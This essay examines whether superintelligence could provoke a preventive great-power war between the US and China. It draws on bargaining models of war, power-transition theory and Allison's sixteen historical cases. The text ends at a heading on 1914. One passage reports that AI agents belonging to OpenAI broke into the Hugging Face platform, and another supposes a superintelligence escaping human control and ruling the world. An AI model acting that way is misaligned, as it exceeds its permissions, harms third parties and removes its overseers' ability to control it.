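# Superintelligence and the risk of great-power war during a change of world order

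## What do superintelligence, great powers and world order mean?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Some scholars and strategists think the first state to do so could dominate every other state, and some of them worry that its rivals would go to war rather than let that happen. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an introduction to research at the US think tank RAND, Mitre and Predd point out that the prospect of very advanced AI coincides with an eroding postwar consensus and a return to open competition between great powers. The question is whether the arrival of superintelligence during such a change would make war between those powers more likely.

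### From AI to superintelligence

In most forecasts, artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, such as writing software, planning a supply line or designing an experiment. Definitions vary, however. Mitre and Predd count both human-level and superhuman AI as AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish them and suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. The difference matters for war because AGI would give a state something like a huge extra workforce of skilled people, which its rivals could at least imagine and plan for, while superintelligence might give it weapons and strategies they could not foresee.

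The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short because of what researchers call an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing. If AI systems can do the job of the engineers who design them, a laboratory can run thousands of copies to produce a better system, which is then better at designing AI. Rendall and colleagues include hardware in this loop, since AI could improve both the design of chips and the means of making them. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can slow down even as the AI researchers get better. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues add that brilliant ideas must still get through procurement and production before they change an economy.

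Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Expected timelines have shortened quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it is already here.

As of December 2026, part of the loop exists. According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, do a crucial share of the engineering behind new AI, and AI systems have begun to improve themselves with minimal human help. Agents are also hard to contain. In July, agents belonging to OpenAI, one of the leading US companies, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This breach was the first in a series of such incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).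 No system yet beats the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, so none is superintelligent.

The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" as its term for AI, which makes this last point easy to miss. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the order in full. It uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so an ordinary chatbot qualifies. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States was the "world leader in superintelligence". He was talking about the current AI industry, not announcing that anyone had crossed the threshold.

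### Great powers and the order between them

A great power is a state with enough military and economic strength to contend with any other state and to influence events far beyond its own region. Every list of great powers includes the United States and China, and most include Russia, largely because of its nuclear arsenal. Lists differ on which other states qualify. In a great-power war, such states fight each other directly rather than through allies or clients. The last one ended in 1945, or in 1953 if China is counted as a great power when its troops fought American ones in Korea.

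An international order is the set of rules, institutions and settled expectations under which states deal with each other, including when they may use force, how they trade and which borders they recognize. No government stands above the states to enforce it. Scholars call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a common ruler, not chaos. Strong states therefore do much of the enforcing, and a hegemon is a state strong enough to set most of the rules. Britain came close to being a hegemon at sea and in trade for much of the nineteenth century. The United States has been the hegemon in the non-communist world since 1945, and its hegemony extended almost everywhere after the Soviet Union collapsed.

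Talk of a changing world order tends to run together three different events:

- A new state takes the lead, as the United States did from Britain over the decades to 1945. The period in which a rising state catches up with or overtakes the leading one is a power transition.
- States adopt new rules for dealing with each other. The United Nations Charter of 1945, for instance, outlawed the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.
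- The state itself takes a new form. In the century or so after the French Revolution, realms that had belonged to ruling families gave way to nation-states, whose governments claimed to act for a people. The legal scholar Philip Bobbitt calls the prevailing form of the state, together with its claim to legitimacy, a constitutional order, and ties such changes to long wars.

These changes need not happen together. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States lost its only peer, but the United Nations Charter stayed the same and Russia took over the Soviet seat on the Security Council. Decolonisation made overseas empire illegitimate and more than doubled UN membership, but the United States was the strongest state both before and after it. So evidence about one kind of change does not carry over to the others. If rising states have often fought the states they overtook, it does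 not follow that new rules or new kinds of state also require a war.

Superintelligence might bring all three. On who leads, Trump wrote in his administration's AI strategy of July 2025 that technological breakthroughs of this kind could "reshape the global balance of power", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. On rules, the strategy opens by predicting that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards", as quoted in Asia Times. The Chinese government is competing for that role too. It has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as a spokesperson noted in Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). In August another spokesperson objected to a reported American plan to tell partner countries that they could not belong to overlapping AI groupings, according to Xinhua's *China opposes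 camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

Governments have said less about the form of the state. It might come under pressure, because a state whose machines did most of the work and fighting would need its citizens much less than nation-states have needed theirs. A more drastic possibility is that the leading state becomes the ruler of the rest, which Rendall and colleagues describe as a move from anarchy to hierarchy. They add that if a superintelligence escaped human control, it might end up at the top of the hierarchy itself.

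### Preventive war and pre-emptive attack

A preventive war is one that a state begins now for fear of being weaker later. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a plain example. Few people in Washington expected Iraq to attack at any moment, but George W. Bush's administration argued that an Iraq with nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous to face some years on. A pre-emptive attack is one that a state makes in the belief that its enemy is about to strike. On 5 June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Egypt had moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and Israel's leaders thought that an attack was close. (Historians still argue over whether they were right.)

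Preventive and pre-emptive war are confused in practice, partly because pre-emption has a better legal and moral reputation. The Bush administration, for example, called its doctrine of preventive war pre-emptive. A strike to keep a rival from building superintelligence would be preventive, because the rival would be about to gain the ability to attack rather than about to attack. The strike would not have to begin as a war. It might be a cyberattack or missile strike on a data centre, and whether war followed would depend on the rival's response.

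### Washington, Beijing and Taiwan

American leaders talk about AI as a race to be won. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance". That November, in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, Trump compared the effort he wanted with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. When the heads of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026, Trump replied "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that rushed regulation would lose the race to China. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports both remarks. China's government rejects this view of AI. Its foreign ministry answered the September appeals, in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*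 (2026), by criticising confrontation and "vicious competition". President Xi Jinping had warned in June of a "loss of control" over AI, and in July said that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. A government that is behind has every reason to ask others to share, and Beijing does not want to slow down either. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing regards a slower pace as a way for America to assert technological dominance. Still, Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

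Chips tie this rivalry to the much older dispute over Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory. On 4 December Trump told reporters that the microchip is the most powerful weapon in the world, according to the Russian state agency ПРАЙМ's *Трамп назвал микрочип самой мощной техникой в мире* (2026). Taiwan controls more than 90 per cent of leading-edge production, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, and even chips made in the United States are sent there for packaging, the last delicate step. Sherry Hsiao, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, argues that AI has raised the island's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. China wanted Taiwan long before language models became important, and its regulators are now considering whether to stop Chinese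 firms from using overseas factories for their advanced chips. That bears on what TRT World's *Taiwan plans to keep 'most advanced' chip production on home soil* calls the "silicon shield", the hope that China will spare an industry the whole world needs and that the United States will defend it. If China learned to do without Taiwanese chips, it would lose less by cutting everyone else off from them. American intelligence agencies assess that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027. But Xi warned Trump in May of conflict if the two countries mishandled the question of Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to lead to war.

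### The argument that superintelligence leads to war

The central argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals if it chose to.
2. The rivals would see that advantage coming while they could still act.
3. They would not believe any promise of restraint, because the leading state would later have both the power and the motive to break it. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem.
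4. An attack could stop the leading state's project, or delay it for long enough to matter.
5. So the state that is behind has reason to attack.

The argument concludes only that a state would have a reason to attack, and stronger reasons not to attack could outweigh it. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so the attacker would have to fear its rival's future power more than its present arsenal. The argument also needs all four premises to be true. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only about 24 per cent. But they are not independent, and two of them are in tension, because a very fast intelligence explosion makes a decisive advantage more plausible but leaves rivals less time to notice and respond.

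However, leaders can act on a false premise. If a government took "whoever wins AI, wins" literally, it might attack to prevent a rival's dominance even if superintelligence would never have delivered it. Khaleej Times quotes an interview in which Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's new AI task force, said that "the risk of not being first is high", and a Chinese official could plausibly reach the same view. The later sections test these premises, beginning with the claim that no promise of restraint would be credible.

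## Why can a shift in power cause a war that neither side wants?

War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful deal should usually leave both better off than fighting. The central puzzle about war, according to the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is why wars happen anyway. Even two governments that want the same territory, distrust each other and answer to no higher authority could divide it roughly as a war would have, without the loss of life and money. Explaining a war between rational governments therefore requires saying what stopped them from making that deal.

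### The bargaining range

Fearon imagines two players who must agree on how to split $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. So fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player. Neither should accept less than $30, and both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to fighting. Political scientists call this set of splits the bargaining range.

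More generally, let the whole prize be worth 1, let p be the chance that state A would win a war, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B as shares of the prize. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. If A's share in a peaceful settlement is x, both states prefer the settlement to war whenever

p − a < x < p + b.

The width of this range is a + b, the combined cost of war, so a range exists whenever war has any cost. The balance of power determines where the range lies. A state with a 90 per cent chance of winning will insist on most of the prize, but its weaker opponent still does better to concede that much than to fight. The balance of power alone, whether equal or unequal, therefore does not explain war.

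A government that thinks its survival is in question may regard even the losses of a terrible war as small relative to the stakes, which narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Fearon also assumes that the prize can be divided and that neither government likes all-or-nothing gambles. He gives three reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach a deal in that range: they may bluff, the prize may be impossible to divide, or they may be unable to trust each other's promises.

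### Bluffs and indivisible prizes

Governments know things about their own strength and determination that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to lie about them. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. But they could not use this knowledge to get a better deal. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about their strength, and revealing the war plan would have ruined it. In the $100 game, two players who are each sure of winning will both hold out for $80, and no split can satisfy both.

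A government can misjudge its rival's will in the same way. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing, so the Germans learned little from it. A state can make a threat more believable by doing something a bluffer would not dare to do, such as mobilising its army, but that can itself bring war closer.

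Bluffing cannot fully explain why rivals fight, however. Robert Powell (2006) objects in *War as a Commitment Problem* that if uncertainty were the only obstacle to peace, rivals should become less likely to fight as they learn more about each other. Better information would not have prevented war in the 1930s, when Britain became more likely to fight as it learned more about Hitler. Britain made concessions when it did not know how much he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, it became surer that it was unwilling to give him what he wanted. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east.

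Fearon also thinks that indivisible prizes don't explain much. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 arose from a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one could hold at a time. But governments can usually offer money, make a concession on some other issue or take turns. Powell goes further, arguing that even if a prize cannot be split, the rivals could draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them and none of the destruction. Both would prefer the lottery to war, but the loser might refuse to accept the result and fight anyway. The obstacle is therefore that nobody can enforce a promise to accept the result.

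### A promise that the stronger state would break

A shift in power can cause a war that neither side wants because the rising state cannot make a credible promise. It would like to avoid a war while it is still weak, and would gladly promise to be generous later. But once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise, and its rival knows this from the start.

Suppose two states dispute something that yields 100 a year for ten years, such as the revenue of a province. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning today, but only a 10% chance from next year onwards. War costs each side 50. Suppose also, as in Fearon's model, that the rising state makes the offers and never gives more than it must.

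If the declining state fights now, it can expect

0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 450.

If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year 900 will be left, and fighting for it will be worth only 0.1 × 900 − 50 = 40. The rising state will then offer 40 and no more. Peace is therefore worth at most

100 + 40 = 140,

and the declining state attacks.

War leaves both states worse off, since it is worth 450 to each, while an even division over the ten years would have given each 500. The rising state might sincerely offer that division today. But next year it could break the agreement and offer 40, and the declining state could do no better than accept. To make peace worth as much as war to the declining state, the rising state would have to hand over 410 immediately, but only 100 is available this year.

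As Fearon puts it, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It can fear this without expecting an attack. Neither government in this scenario is mistaken, lying or especially greedy.

How far must power shift before this happens? If q is the declining state's chance of winning next year, peace survives as long as

100 + 900q − 50 ≥ 450,

which means that q must be at least about 0.444. So a fall from 0.5 to 0.45 in one year is safe and a fall to 0.4 is not. But speed matters as well as size. Suppose that the declining state's chance still falls all the way to 0.1, but by 0.05 a year over eight years. The rising state can now buy peace one year at a time. It gives up 95 of the first year's 100, 85 of the second year's, 75 of the third's and so on, and at no point does its rival gain by attacking. The total fall in power is the same as before, and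 there is no war.

Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power during one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example the surplus is 100, because war costs each side 50. Fighting is worth 450 to the rising state this year and 0.9 × 900 − 50 = 760 next year, a shift of 310. The threshold for attacking depends a little on who makes the offers. In Powell's own version of the preventive-war model the declining state makes them, so it can keep the savings from peace. Waiting is then worth 240 rather than 140 and the threshold drops to about 0.333, but a state whose chance of winning is about to fall to 0.1 still attacks.

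A moderate increase in the losses from war would not reduce the declining state's incentive to attack. If each side's losses rose from 50 to 80, the declining state would gain 30 less by fighting now. But its threat to fight next year would also be worth 30 less, so the rising state would offer it 30 less then, and the incentive to attack now would be unchanged. If the rising state makes the offers, losses have to reach 400 before the declining state prefers to wait. Losses in a nuclear war would be far greater than that, so much of the later argument depends on whether superintelligence could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation.

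Like economic growth, an advantage to striking first can shift power suddenly, because a government that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike. In the $100 game, suppose the side that attacks first wins three times out of four. Each player could then get $55 by attacking without warning, and no division of $100 gives both of them $55. Fearon compares the players to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot trust each other not to shoot first. He doubts that this alone often causes wars. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes other problems harder to solve.

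A concession can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed. Similarly, a state that supplied advanced chips as part of a settlement would strengthen its rival for the next round of bargaining.

Powell also argues that war can occur without a shift in power, because deterrence costs money. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to pay to stay ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely, it might be driven to war or to some form of dictatorship. A government in an endless and ruinously expensive AI race might come to think the same way.

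### Which state attacks?

Older theories of power and war mostly neglect bargaining, but they make bolder claims about who starts the fighting. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski published one such theory in 1958, and Joshua Goldstein, in an extract on P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies*, traces a school of research to it. Organski held that the leading state and its friends benefit from the existing order and want to keep it, while a dissatisfied state that grows roughly as powerful as the leader is likely to fight to change it. A wide gap in power keeps the peace, because the challenger cannot win and the leader has no need to fight.

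One objection to Organski's argument is that if everyone can see the challenger growing, the leader can concede a little each year, as in the example of slow decline, and the grievance never builds up. A defender of Organski has to explain why the leader does not do this. Pride and domestic politics are possible explanations, but they rely on more than the balance of power.

Robert Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, starts from Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. He argues that an international order reflects the distribution of power when the strongest states established it. States' power then grows at different rates, while borders, privileges and rules change little. As this mismatch grows, some state concludes that it would gain more than it would lose by trying to change the order, and historically a great war has often decided the outcome. The rising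 state need not strike first, since a declining one may fight to stop the shift in power. The theory is more useful for identifying periods when the risk of war is high than for predicting the year a war will start.

Dale Copeland reverses Organski's prediction, arguing that a dominant military power starts a major war when it expects a deep decline that it cannot stop. His main test case is 1914. Wikisum's study notes on his book, *The Origins of Major War*, summarise his claim that Germany deliberately provoked a crisis in order to fight a rising Russia and make the war look like Russia's fault. Fearon reads the same crisis more cautiously. German leaders did fear Russia's growth, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. In Fearon's view, the fear made them much more willing to risk a war but was not enough to cause one.

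These theories make different predictions about superintelligence. Suppose the United States, already the leading state, were about to build it. No state would overtake another, and the US lead over China would grow. On Organski's theory, that should make war less likely. On Powell's account, the most dangerous time would be just before the lead grew, and China would be the state with a reason to attack. Copeland could agree, because he allows that when only two great powers matter, the weaker one may also start a war to prevent its decline.

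If China were about to build superintelligence first, the roles would change. Organski would expect the newly strong and dissatisfied challenger to attack, while Copeland would worry about the United States. Gilpin would expect pressure on the existing rules in both cases, whoever fired first. The usual description of China as the rising power and the United States as the declining one is therefore a poor guide here. China's economy has grown faster than America's for decades, but an American breakthrough in AI could make China the declining state within a year. (The next section looks at how often overtaking has in fact led to war.)

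### Power that a government builds on purpose

In the worked example, no government chooses the shift in power. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. If its rivals can observe that choice perfectly, they can prevent both the investment and a war by threatening to attack as soon as the investment begins.

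With the same numbers, the rising state would get 550 over the ten years and its rival 450 if the balance of power stayed even. If the rising state openly started a weapons programme that would cut its rival's chance of winning to 0.1, the rival would attack at once and the rising state would get only 450, so the rising state does not start the programme.

Secrecy changes this, because a state that could hide the programme would give its rival the usual 50 this year, reveal its new strength next year and end up with 910 in total. The rival knows this, so it cannot feel safe just because its spies have found nothing. Suppose it puts the chance of a hidden programme at h. Even if it receives the whole 100 this year, waiting is worth 100 + 400 if there is no programme and 100 + 40 if there is, an average of 500 − 360h. That is less than 450 once h exceeds about 14 per cent. A rational government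 might therefore attack a state that probably had no hidden programme. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows the danger of acting on such a fear, since the weapons programmes that the US government had feared did not exist.

Building superintelligence would also be a choice, and rivals could see it only in part. But unlike the equipment in a secret weapons programme, the data centres and models also earn money, help scientists and run ordinary businesses. A government that stopped building them would give up much more than a military advantage, so a rival would need a more frightening threat to make it stop. The rival also could not treat the investment alone as evidence of a plan to dominate anyone.

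### Superintelligence as a commitment problem

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. He thinks secrecy will add to the risk of war. Satellites can count tanks and give a fair idea of a data centre's capacity, but they cannot show what software it is running. This problem will get worse as developers keep their best models to themselves for longer, though well-placed spies could supply some of the missing information.

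Delaney worries more about commitment. States often keep treaties because they would lose trade and allies by breaking them. He puts the chance that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50 per cent. It might outgrow the rest of the world, invent new weapons or find a way to prevent nuclear retaliation. Such a country would no longer have to care what other states thought of its conduct, so no promise made beforehand would bind it. Its rivals would then have a self-interested case for a preventive war (Delaney calls it pre-emptive). He thinks that if the country could somehow guarantee to leave others alone and share the wealth, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

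An intelligence explosion would fit Powell's condition well, because it might compress decades of change in relative power into the time diplomats need for one round of talks. The permanence of the advantage adds to the danger, because when the stakes last longer, even a modest shift in power can make war worthwhile for the declining state. If the disputed good in the example lasted fifty years instead of ten, that state would attack whenever it expected its chance of winning to fall below about 0.49, rather than 0.444.

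But much depends on Delaney's estimate of 50 per cent. One reader, who said he had studied the question, put the figure below 10 per cent. He argued that it would be extremely hard to reliably defeat a nuclear second strike or to become much better than the best human hackers, and that there are possible defences against drone swarms. In the worked example, suppose that a rival is certain to reach superintelligence next year. The other state's chance of winning falls to 0.1 if superintelligence gives the rival a decisive advantage, and stays at 0.5 if it does not. As with the hidden weapons programme, attacking is the better choice if the probability of a decisive advantage is above about 14 per cent. A government that shared Delaney's view would therefore attack, and one that shared his critic's view would wait. The real threshold would be different, and much higher if the war might be nuclear.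 Still, a government's choice between war and peace could depend on this estimate, which thoughtful people have not been able to agree on.

Another reader doubted that governments would feel threatened in time. He expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product while its military uses developed quietly, so rivals would react as they did to the spread of computers rather than to the arrival of nuclear weapons. The objection is serious because a state does not fight to prevent a decline it has not noticed. But Trump's remarks about AI and microchips make it harder to believe, since they could make Beijing worry about what Washington would do with a lead, even if Beijing disagrees with him.

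### Are states single rational actors?

In the examples so far, each state behaves like one sensible person. Fearon assumes this to find out whether war is possible even between rational states, and he does not claim that it is true. He thinks it very important in practice that leaders may benefit from a war while their people suffer the losses.

Powell shows how a divided state can fight when a united one would not. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would destroy a tenth of the territory's value. War is then worth 45 to each state, so both should prefer any settlement that gives each between 45 and 55. Now suppose one state has two factions, and whichever holds power takes 80 per cent of what the state has and leaves the rest to the other. The ruling faction thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of keeping power if it makes peace,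 and an 80 per cent chance if it fights and wins.

Under peace the ruling faction can expect 44 per cent of what the state gets, so the best settlement the other state would offer, 55, is worth only about 24 to it. After a victory it can expect 68 per cent, so war is worth 0.68 × 45, or about 31. The faction therefore chooses war, although the country as a whole would do better with the settlement. The opposition could prevent this by promising the faction a generous share after it lost office, but the same commitment problem arises inside the country, because the faction would have no reason to believe the promise.

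AI complicates this further because private companies build the most advanced American systems. A president who sincerely promised restraint would have to make those companies comply, and might not know exactly what their unreleased models could do. A foreign government would have to trust both the president and the companies. But internal divisions can also make war less likely. Generals may doubt that an attack would succeed, allies may refuse to help, and business leaders who trade with the rival have reason to object. Which effect is stronger depends on the country and on who controls the decision to go to war.

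Rationality is the more doubtful assumption. In theory, two rational governments with the same information should agree about who would win a war, so they can disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't. Fearon admits that real analysts may disagree simply because war is complicated. He also says that he knows of no clear case in which leaders saw an opponent stand firm and lowered their estimate of their own chances of victory, although they often revise their view of the opponent's determination. If leaders are that slow to learn about armies they can observe, they are unlikely to do better with superintelligence, which nobody has ever used in a war. The declining state in the worked example knows that its chance of winning will fall to 0.1, but a real government would have to guess, and the officials advising it might skew their estimates to protect their budgets.

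Even perfect knowledge of power and costs would not make these wars predictable. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ends in war is much like explaining why a coin came up heads. Two rivalries with the same shift in power and the same costs of fighting could therefore end differently.

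## How often has one great power's overtaking of another ended in war?

The best-known answer is twelve times out of sixteen. It comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, whose team at Harvard searched the past five centuries for rising powers that threatened to displace a ruling one. Allison calls the danger Thucydides's trap, because Thucydides wrote that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made their war inevitable. The full list appears in the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015):

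| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war |
| Early 16th century | France | Hapsburgs | War |
| 16th and 17th centuries | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | War |
| Early 17th century | Hapsburgs | Sweden | War |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | War |
| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Great Britain | War |
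| Late 18th to early 19th century | Britain | France | War |
| Mid-19th century | France and Britain | Russia | War |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | War |
| Late 19th to early 20th century | China and Russia | Japan | War |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No war |
| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | War |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | War |
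| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | War |
| 1940s to 1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war |
| 1990s to present | Britain and France | Germany | No war |

Twelve of the sixteen cases ended in war, but that 75 per cent rate is a poor estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China. Even if the cases were a random sample of a larger number, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 50 and 90 per cent. The estimate also has more serious problems than the small number of cases.

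### What the sixteen cases leave out

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, Allison's team chose its cases from standard histories rather than by formula. It looked for rivalries described as a contest between a rising and a ruling power, and followed *The New Cambridge Modern History* where historians disagreed. It counts a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. The team says it aimed to include every case since 1500 rather than a sample, which should avoid the usual problems of selection bias. But scholars have no agreed measure of national power, as the team admits, so nobody can check whether the list is complete.

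*Roundtable XII-2* (2020), by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, discusses the political scientist Steve Chan's book-length critique of Allison's argument. One contributor, Jack Levy, objects that Allison mixes contests for regional leadership with contests for global leadership. Neither Prussia, when it fought France in 1870, nor Japan, when it attacked Russia in 1904, was trying to replace Britain as leader of the global order. The labels "rising" and "ruling" are also hard to apply consistently. The table lists the Hapsburgs as the rising power against France and, in the next row, as the ruling power against the Ottomans, although Charles V, elected emperor in 1519, fought both.

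The most damaging gap is the lack of a comparison group. To find out whether overtaking makes war more likely, we need to know how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other. If every pair of rivals fought at least once in fifty years, a rate of twelve in sixteen would mean that overtaking made them more peaceful. Such frequent war is plausible for the earlier cases. The great powers were at war 95 per cent of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, according to *The Past and Future of War*, and at least four of Allison's twelve wars come from that period.

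A comparison group would also include little-known peaceful declines. Russia, for example, fell behind Germany economically in the 1870s and 1880s but did not attack. Chan lists many great-power wars that broke out without any overtaking.

Hanania notes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that an appendix to Allison's book treats the objection that the data set is small as one of seven "straw men". A historian can learn from sixteen cases without computing a probability from them, but then the twelve-in-sixteen figure should carry little weight, and the argument has to rest on what happened in each case.

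### Statistical tests

Organski tested his theory of power transition with his student Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). They followed pairs of the strongest states over periods of roughly twenty years and recorded whether the two were about equal in economic output, whether one overtook the other, and whether they fought a major war. One state overtook the other in ten of their twenty observations, and war occurred in five of those ten and in none of the rest.

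The difference between half and none is large, and it would be unlikely to arise by chance if the twenty observations were independent. But the five pairs that fought did so in only four wars: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. Chan and Levy think the first two should be excluded when the subject is the global order, which would leave the result dependent on two wars that both involved Germany. Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory in the roundtable, concedes that there are too few transitions at the top of the international system for general statistical conclusions. Researchers have therefore extended the tests to regional and lesser powers. Rhamey reports that these tests consistently find war more likely between states of roughly equal power. Researchers still dispute which state attacks, and whether it does so before or after the overtaking.

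In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow doubt that the moment of overtaking matters in itself. If both governments can see the shift coming, the rising state's growth from 60 to 70 per cent of the other's strength should change their demands much as growth from 90 to 100 per cent would. Their statistical analysis also shows that any measure of a state's strength has to include support from its allies. A declining state tends to look for allies, so a rising state may pass it in resources well before overtaking it in total strength.

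Their model also gives a surprising answer about speed. Suppose a transition runs from time −1 to time 1, and the two states are equally strong at time 0. At each moment the rising state may demand concessions, and the declining state may resist or give way. Lecture notes titled *War and Power* work out a version in which a declining state that is neutral about risk resists until

t = 1 − √(12C/γ),

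where γ is the speed of the shift and C is the cost of war to the declining state. (On this scale, holding the whole disputed prize from start to finish is worth 2.) If C is 0.05 and γ is 0.3, the state stops resisting at about −0.41, well before the two are equal. If power shifts twice as fast, it goes on resisting until time 0. A state that is declining quickly has more to lose by giving way, so it holds out longer.

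Kim and Morrow find that a rising state is less willing to fight if it is growing fast, since it can get more by waiting. It is more willing if it dislikes the status quo, likes taking risks or expects to lose little in a war. War in their model requires both a challenge and resistance, and a faster shift in power makes the declining state more willing to fight but the rising state less willing.

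That seems to contradict Powell, who argues that a large, rapid shift can be enough to cause a war. They differ because Powell assumes the declining state can attack a rival that has made no demands. That assumption is the better one for an attack on a rival's AI project, because a state can attack a data centre whether or not its owner has demanded anything.

The damage a declining state would suffer in a war also matters more in this model than in the previous section's example, because the state avoids that damage by giving way. If the damage would exceed a sixth of the whole prize's value, the state gives way from the start, however fast the shift is.

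Most tests measure states' power at the time, but a preventive attacker acts on the power it expects its rival to have later. Bell and Johnson tried to measure that expectation in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They used a statistical model of each state's future power to predict who would start wars. In a pair of states, the better one state's expected future chance of winning, the more likely the other was to start a war against it. This is the most direct statistical support for the idea that fear of decline causes war, although leaders' real expectations may have differed from the model's.

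### What declining powers usually do

Declining great powers have mostly cut back. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent collected eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking by economic output. In at least eleven of them, and perhaps as many as fifteen, the declining state retrenched, meaning it reduced its military spending or its commitments abroad, or shifted burdens to allies. States that declined faster tended to retrench more. On this evidence, preventive war is an unusual response to decline, and a steeper decline does not automatically lead to more violence. But a government can retrench only if it expects to be safe with less, and a state facing a rival's superintelligence might not expect that.

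The kind of government may matter too. Randall Schweller argues in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that leaders of declining authoritarian states have preferred preventive war, while no democracy has ever started one against a rising challenger. (The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was preventive, but Iraq was not about to overtake the United States.) If this pattern held, the United States would be less likely than China to start a preventive war if it were falling behind in AI. But the number of cases is again small, and the Soviet Union, whose decline was the largest of any authoritarian power since 1945, did not start such a war.

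### Germany and Russia, 1914

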